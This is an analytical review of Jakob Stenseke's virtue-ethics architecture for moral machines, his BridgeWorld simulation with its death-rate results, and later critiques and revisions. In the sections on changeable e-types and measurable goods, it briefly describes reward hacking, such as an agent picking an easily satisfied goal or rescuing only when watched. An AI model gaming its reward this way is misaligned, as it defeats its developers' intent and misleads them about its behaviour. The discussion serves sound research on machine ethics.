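An agent may have done well because of moral luck, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the way circumstances beyond a person's control affect how others judge her. Of two equally brave robot lifeguards, the one on the more crowded beach will perform more rescues and receive more praise. Stenseke suggests two further conditions in a footnote. X could reject Y if it knows that Y succeeded only because of its circumstances, or it could require an e-value so high that luck is an improbable explanation. The second condition is easier to program, but a crowded beach is a lasting advantage,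 so even a long record of success there wouldn't rule out luck.

The two conditions also take the e-type as given, so the exemplar among selfish agents is the most successful egoist. This is a serious limitation if exemplars are meant to correct a learner's values, as a wise friend might, but it matters less if they are meant to help agents with a suitable goal learn faster.

What X can copy from Y depends on what it can observe. If it has access to Y's networks, it can copy their weights. If it can see only Y's e-type and e-value, it can identify Y as an exemplar and imitate its behaviour. If it can see only Y's behaviour, it may be unable to tell whether Y meets the conditions. Humans don't have a formally defined e-type, so Stenseke expects the scheme to work mainly between artificial agents, for example in simulations.

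Agents can also learn from others who are not exemplars. If the lifeguard sees someone else's action produce a result that counts as good under its own e-type, it can reinforce that action in itself, provided it can recognise and perform it. Similarly, it can learn to avoid actions that turned out badly for others.

### Agents that change their own goals

So far the agent has only learned how to reach its goal, but people sometimes revise the goal itself. Stenseke's example is Ewa, a woman who lives for fame and fortune. A wise elder tells her that this is not what she truly wants. The elder is wrong by Ewa's current values, but Ewa gradually becomes convinced that she has neglected love and friendship, and she begins to cultivate different virtues. The puzzle is how people can use their current values to judge whether other values would be better.

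A machine could have an e-type that changes with experience, but Stenseke is wary of the idea. An agent free to explore new conceptions of flourishing might arrive at one that conflicts with human values. It might also engage in reward hacking, obtaining a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. An agent that can rewrite its e-type can do this simply by picking a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

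Stenseke does see two uses for changeable e-types. Exemplars might guide the change, although his own conditions make this difficult because an agent can only choose exemplars that already share its e-type. He also proposes searching across a simulated population for e-types that satisfy individuals while keeping the group prosperous. This would help in a tragedy of the commons, where people pursuing their own interests ruin a resource they all need. The search would evaluate e-types by how the population fares, so no agent would have to judge its own values.

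### "Consequentialism with an extra layer"

An agent that trains its virtues on outcomes invites an obvious objection, which Stenseke raises himself: the design may be simply "consequentialism with an extra layer". The mathematical description he published in 2022 makes the objection look stronger. It treats the agent as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

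Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here Φ is the eudaimonic reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines the weight given to later rewards. If Φ measured well-being, a consequentialist could use the same formula.

Stenseke replies that outcomes drive the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. This is true, and it affects how the agent behaves. The utilitarian program Jeremy calculates the utility of each option before it chooses. The trained lifeguard doesn't forecast outcomes; its courage network takes in the danger signal and determines whether it goes or stays. If a new current made rescues hopeless, a utilitarian program with that information would stop at once. The lifeguard would keep diving in until bad outcomes had retrained it, unless its network already took currents into account.

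But a consequentialist doesn't have to calculate before every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* entry distinguishes virtue ethics from virtue theory, which also includes accounts of virtue from rival approaches such as utilitarianism. Julia Driver gives a utilitarian account. As *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* summarises it, virtues are dispositions that systematically produce good consequences, and they do not require good motives or intentions. Stenseke defines a virtue as a trait that helps an agent to increase some good, which is hard to distinguish from Driver's view when the good is a moral one. His reply therefore shows that the agent doesn't act like a utilitarian calculator, but it leaves open whether the underlying theory of virtue is consequentialist.

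With other e-types, the design isn't consequentialist in the usual sense either. An agent that seeks praise promotes its own standing, while consequentialists normally care about everyone's good.

For Aristotle, acting virtuously is a large part of flourishing, not just a means to some separate result. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) describes a design closer to this idea, in which the agent's objective is excellence in the virtues themselves. Its example is a simplified role-playing game in which the agent is an immigration officer with a family. Rewarding compassion itself would answer the objection better than rewarding results. But someone would have to decide which of the officer's choices were compassionate, which brings back the disagreements about virtue that Stenseke hoped to avoid.

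Stenseke criticised the model by Govindarajulu and colleagues as consequentialist, but his reply would also defend that model against the charge, because its learners act from acquired traits too. He notes in a footnote that the two objections are similar but doesn't withdraw his criticism.

### What developers have to supply

The design leaves the choice of e-type to human developers. Stenseke points out that builders of other moral machines face similar choices, since a consequentialist has to define the good and a deontologist has to choose the right duties. That is fair, but it means virtue ethics doesn't let developers avoid the hardest decision. Leaving the choice to them also raises Ryan Tonkens's question, which Stenseke takes up, of whether engineers can build agents more virtuous than themselves.

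Developers also have to provide labelled data for the input and outcome networks. The people who label scenes "courage" or "honesty" put a great deal of their own moral understanding into that data. The agent learns by trial and error how to respond to a situation that calls for courage, but it learns from the labels how to recognize one.

The scheme assumes that moral goods can be measured, which Stenseke calls a "rather strong assumption". He argues that even if no machine can grasp the full depth of human values, in some areas a machine may still legitimately increase a good that people know how to count. Food deliveries are a plausible example. The dignity of a patient in a care home is much harder to count, and Stenseke expects robots to work in care homes, among other places.

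A measurable substitute also gives the agent something to exploit. In the 2021 paper, Stenseke mentions reward hacking only in connection with agents that change their e-types, though in 2022 he described it as a general problem for reward functions. An agent with a fixed e-type is vulnerable too. A lifeguard that wants praise, for example, might learn to attempt rescues only in front of a crowd. Berberich and Diepold compare such measures to school grades, which stop reflecting a pupil's education if the pupil cares only about grades. They propose keeping the agent uncertain about its own reward function, so that it is less inclined to exploit that function. Stenseke's design has no comparable safeguard.

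Developers may not notice such a fault by inspecting the agent, because large neural networks are opaque. Stenseke warns that, in the worst case, an agent might behave immorally and nobody would be able to understand why. He hopes that research on how networks work internally will help. Berberich and Diepold think that virtue ethics makes the problem worse, since a deontologist can cite the duty she followed, while a virtuous agent would have to explain how experience had formed its character. The lifeguard with a single weight is easy to inspect, because anyone can read that w is 0.7 and work out when it will dive in. But it needs another network to tell a drowning child from a noisy one, and networks capable of that are opaque.

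## What a simulation and later authors made of the design

In 2022, Stenseke turned part of his design into a working program. He built a simulated world called BridgeWorld with 100 agents that could drown or starve, and counted the deaths under different e-types. The most successful agents died about a quarter less often than agents that learned nothing. He presents the program as the first implementation of moral machines based solely on virtue ethics, though it tests only the simplest part of the architecture. In later work, he came to doubt that builders should start from a moral theory.

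### Life on five islands

BridgeWorld has a central island, where the agents live, and four surrounding islands joined to it by bridges. Food grows on only one of the four at a time, and its location changes every four days. Each day, every agent crosses to one of the islands, collects 1.25 units of food if food is growing there, walks back and eats one unit. On the way out it has a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent with less than one unit left at mealtime starves. A new agent, usually given the average of two other agents' virtues, replaces each one that dies, so the population stays at 100.

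The agents have three virtues. Honesty determines whether an agent tells others where the food is or sends them to the wrong island. Courage determines whether it tries to rescue someone who has fallen off the bridge it crossed that day, though both may drown. Generosity determines whether it gives food to a beggar. None of these acts benefits the helper at the time, but anyone may fall in or go hungry later, so a population of egoists suffers from its members' choices, as in a tragedy of the commons.

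Honesty matters in the simulation because agents can barely feed themselves even with good information, and agents that lie starve their neighbours. With Stenseke's settings, an agent has to eat 4 units of food over four days. It would collect about 2.4 if it searched at random until it found the food, and about 4.1 if it learned the right island after the first day.

Each virtue is a number between −1 and +1 that starts at a random value. Courage runs from cowardice at −1 to recklessness at +1. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the stream level, a random number in the same range that represents how dangerous the water is. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above zero, and shares food if its generosity is above zero. Whenever an agent responds to another, the learning system changes the relevant number by 0.1, in a direction that depends on whether the agent's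 e-value rose or fell.

The published rule for that direction is odd because a gain in e-value raises a positive number but lowers a negative one. An agent with a courage of −0.2 would become more cowardly if praised for rescuing somebody from calm water. The software may handle this better, since the learning function also receives the action and the stream level. The published formula for begging also has a fault. It makes generous agents more likely to beg, although according to the accompanying text, selfish agents should be.

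### How brave should an agent be?

Stenseke doesn't calculate the best level of courage, but his rules imply that it is exactly 0. A rescue always succeeds at a stream level of −1 and always fails at +1. At 0, half the attempts save the swimmer and half kill two agents, which averages one death per attempt, the same as if nobody had tried. Attempting a rescue reduces the expected number of deaths when the stream level is below 0 and increases it when the level is above 0.

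Suppose that all agents have the same courage c and that every stream level is equally likely. Let t = (c + 1)/2, which is the fraction of falls in which somebody attempts a rescue. In the remaining 1 − t, one agent dies. Attempts fail with an average probability of t/2 and each failure kills two, which adds t × t/2 × 2 = t². The expected number of deaths per fall is therefore

1 − t + t²

This equals 1 in a population of cowards (t = 0) or reckless agents (t = 1), and 0.75 at the midpoint, which is Aristotle's golden mean here. About ten of the 100 agents fall in each day, so about ten die each day at either extreme and about 7.5 at the midpoint.

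Honesty and generosity don't work this way. An agent with an honesty of 0.1 tells the truth as reliably as one at 0.9. A generous agent gives food to every beggar it meets, even when it is about to starve, because its decision doesn't depend on how much food it has. No generosity value can therefore produce the sensible policy of sharing only a surplus. Stenseke concedes that honesty in BridgeWorld may be "simply good" and that his version is unconventional. Aristotle, by contrast, placed truthfulness between boastfulness and understatement.

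### Which agents survived

Stenseke compared three e-types. The selfish e-type rewards an agent for ignoring drowning swimmers and beggars, and punishes it for helping them. It neither rewards nor punishes lying or telling the truth, because neither affects the agent's own supplies. Under the praise/blame e-type, other agents praise truth-tellers, rescuers and givers, and blame liars, cowards and egoists.

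The third e-type produced the best results, but Stenseke never defines it. He says he will describe three e-types, describes only two, and later calls the third a "selfish-selfless hybrid". Since the learning function receives the stream level, the hybrid may reward rescues in calm water and punish them in rough water, but that is a guess. Readers can't tell what the most successful agents were learning to do without the software, which Stenseke offers on request.

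Stenseke tested each e-type with and without moral exemplars, and added a baseline of agents that neither learned nor had an e-type. In the exemplar conditions, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and copied all of the partner's virtue values if the partner had the same e-type and a higher e-value. He ran each of the seven conditions ten times, for 1,000 days per run.

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day |
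|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | 0.51 | 12.3 |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 0.26 | 15.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.08 | 0.91 | 20.4 |
| Praise/blame | 2.22 | 0.04 | 11.1 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.29 | 0.08 | 11.4 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.84 | 0.03 | 9.2 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.80 | 0.03 | 9.0 |

The death rate is the total number of deaths divided by the number of days, then by 5. The division by 5 only makes the graphs easier to compare, so the last column multiplies the rate by 5 to give deaths per day. Without that step, a death rate of 3 could look like three deaths a day, which would be impossible for selfish agents because ten fall in each day and nobody helps them.

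The choice of e-type, or goal, mattered most. With the same architecture and the same three virtues, the simulation lost about nine agents a day under one goal and fifteen under another. This supports Stenseke's claim that the design can serve different ends, both good and bad.

Learning from praise and blame worked barely better than no learning, which surprised Stenseke. He attributes this partly to the recklessness and self-sacrifice that praise encourages in a harsh environment, and the arithmetic of rescue supports this explanation. If agents earn praise for every rescue attempt, their courage rises towards +1, where drownings are as frequent as among cowards. The praised agents' advantage over the selfish ones must then come mostly from honesty and shared food.

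Even the small advantage over the baseline could be due to chance, since the gap of 0.23 is less than half the baseline's standard deviation and there were only ten runs. Stenseke reports no significance test. Evolution also helped the baseline agents somewhat, because the most self-sacrificing died before they could pass on their virtues. In one run, the agents' average courage fell to −0.45 and their average generosity to −0.28.

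Exemplars helped only the hybrid agents, reducing deaths by about 0.2 a day. Among the selfish agents, they raised deaths from about 15 to 20 a day, and Stenseke doesn't explain why. The most likely cause is that lying spreads. The selfish e-type never corrects lying, and a learner copies all three of its exemplar's virtues at once, so a successful egoist that happens to lie will pass on the habit. The large variation between runs fits this explanation, because a population could settle on lying or truth-telling by chance.

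### An easy test

Stenseke assigned each situation to a virtue by hand, so a cry for help always goes to courage. The agent never has to work out what kind of situation it is in or whether a reaction counts as praise. The simulation therefore doesn't test the input and outcome networks, which a real robot would need for much of its moral judgment. Virtues also can't conflict. Stenseke acknowledges both omissions and adds that events in BridgeWorld happen one at a time, whereas real events overlap.

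Every experiment also used a population with a single e-type, so the results don't show whether agents trained on praise, or on the hybrid e-type, could survive among egoists. That is the harder half of the problem Stenseke set himself. In explaining why he built BridgeWorld, he says that selfless agents in a mixed population would be exploited by freeloaders, and that a group needs some way to suppress exploiters to prosper.

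He also did not include any agents built on a rival theory. The fixed rule "attempt a rescue if the stream level is below zero" would minimise drownings from the first day without any learning. Stenseke considers the objection that his model is "deontology in disguise", since its agents appear to follow rules such as "if courage is above zero, save the swimmer". He answers, as he did Bauer, that traits are for situations without a simple rule, but in BridgeWorld there always is one. The simulation shows that agents can learn useful dispositions from a reward, but it gives no reason to prefer such agents to ones that follow rules.

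Stenseke acknowledges that death rate, the simulation's measure of success, is a "crude" utilitarian measure that ignores equality, freedom, respect and justice. No agent in the simulation can observe it, and a designer outside BridgeWorld may not have such a figure. For other virtues, he would use human judges. For example, people should assess a machine's politeness by talking to it, without considering whether it makes the whole system happier.

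Stenseke suggests trying the agents on simpler problems from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, to look for "evolutionary stable virtues", traits that a population would keep once it had them. He also suggests giving the agents larger networks, more virtues and a reward that tracks several values at once, which would let researchers study the conflicts that BridgeWorld leaves out.

### A border post instead of a bridge

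Ajay Vishwanath, whom Stenseke thanks for comments on the BridgeWorld paper, took up the second problem with four colleagues in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, which cites both the 2021 design and the simulation. They credit Stenseke with showing that the framework can be implemented, then propose an alternative.

Stenseke's agents learn by reinforcement, so Vishwanath and colleagues overdraw the contrast between their own approach, based on reinforcement learning, and his connectionist framework. They also list him among the advocates of reinforcement learning. The two approaches do differ in where they put virtue. In Stenseke's framework, developers define the agent's goal in a reward function. Vishwanath and colleagues would leave the reward unchanged and add a term to the objective function that favours certain kinds of behaviour, a technique called policy regularisation. An agent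 could then pursue its usual reward and still have an incentive to act fairly.

Their model for a training ground is the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer. The officer earns a salary for correct decisions about travellers' documents and is penalised for mistakes. If the officer earns too little, the family goes hungry and falls ill, and eventually somebody dies. The officer can take bribes to help pay the bills, bend the rules for humane reasons, or admit a spy whose importance becomes clear only much later.

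Vishwanath and colleagues prefer games of this kind, which they call systemic, to scripted games in which a developer writes each dilemma by hand. In a systemic game, the player does the same job repeatedly and moral problems emerge from it. Stamping a passport may be fair to a traveller, disloyal to the state and ruinous for the officer's children. The agent would have to work out which virtues apply, whereas BridgeWorld's agents face situations already assigned to a particular virtue. But the paper is a proposal and offers no evidence that agents trained in such games would learn better than Stenseke's.

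They also argue that artificial virtuous agents count as explicit ethical agents because the agents can learn to be moral from experience, although they suspect that James Moor would call them implicit. That label would be reasonable for BridgeWorld's agents, which have a number labelled "courage" but no moral premises to reason from. Relabelling the number would not change their behaviour.

### Stenseke's second thoughts

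Stenseke later criticised the strategy named in his 2021 title, going from theory to machine implementation. In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), as he summarises it in his thesis, he argues that present machines lack the capacities that would justify using a moral theory as a blueprint. An agent must understand causes for consequentialism to be useful to it. It must also understand other people's minds and be able to weigh moral theories against each other when they conflict. Without these capacities, it will miss the features of a situation that the theory presupposes.

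This criticism also applies to virtue ethics. BridgeWorld's agents can't form any idea of what a liar intends or what a beggar feels, and their courage is a response to a single number. Stenseke contrasts the "more optimistic vision" of his two papers on virtuous agents with the "more skeptical view" of his 2023 paper. He doesn't abandon moral theory, but says it is futile unless builders ground it in the human practices it is meant to serve.

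Stenseke also examined the limits of moral machines in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires as it grows. A problem is intractable if these requirements grow so fast that no realistic computer could solve large cases exactly. Stenseke reports that nearly all the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable. Machines that learn their morals face the same limits, since learning takes time and draws on knowledge, and complicated lessons may take very long to learn.

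Stenseke had already hinted at this in a footnote to the BridgeWorld paper. An agent that can't observe its situation directly, such as any real robot, has to estimate it from what it perceives. The footnote cites a proof that finding the best policy for such an agent is undecidable when it plans over an unlimited future, so no algorithm can do it in every case. These results rule out a machine guaranteed to find the ideal character. They are less of a problem for one that settles for a decent approximation, which is all that people manage, and they don't favour the rival theories, which face the same problem.

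By 2025, Stenseke was advising builders to start with a practice and bring in theory later, which he notes contradicts the subtitle of his own thesis, where the phrase "from theory to machine implementation" appears again. He says a builder should first pick a human activity, such as care for the elderly, in which handing morally significant decisions to a machine is justified and desirable. The activity supplies technical details, including what the machine must be able to do and where it will work, and norms, such as a profession's code of ethics or what people expect of a good carer. The builder uses these to work out which capacities the machine needs. If existing methods can't provide them, Stenseke advises dropping the machine and putting the effort elsewhere.

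He thinks this order also makes disagreement easier to handle. People can argue endlessly about why an action is right, but a self-driving car has a limited range of actions in any situation, and its builders only have to agree on which one it takes. That is true, but builders who have to prepare a car for unforeseen situations still need some reasons that carry over from one case to the next, and moral theories are attempts to supply them.

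Stenseke also gave up a plan to develop moral benchmarks, standard tests for comparing moral machines. He came to believe that morality has too many dimensions to measure the way engineers measure image recognition. In 2022 he had still hoped that simple games might provide benchmarks for how well groups of agents coordinate. Those may still be possible, since coordination is easier to score than goodness. But by his later view, a low death rate in BridgeWorld would not be a good measure of how moral the agents are.

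Stenseke's architecture can stay largely as it is despite this change of method. He now describes the 2021 paper as a "generic blueprint" for builders to adapt to particular practices, and denies that it was theory-first. That description fits some of the paper, where he already said that a machine's virtues depend on its role, rejected a single moral module for all machines, and left the e-type for developers to fill in.

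But in the paper, Stenseke worked in the order he now advises against. He designed a component for each of the main concepts of virtue ethics and left the choice of the machine's job until afterwards. He followed the same order with BridgeWorld, designing the environment to exercise three virtues he had already chosen. Under his later advice, a builder who started with real lifeguards would ask what they do all day, and might find that spotting a swimmer in trouble matters more than courage, or that the beach needs a better alarm rather than a moral machine.
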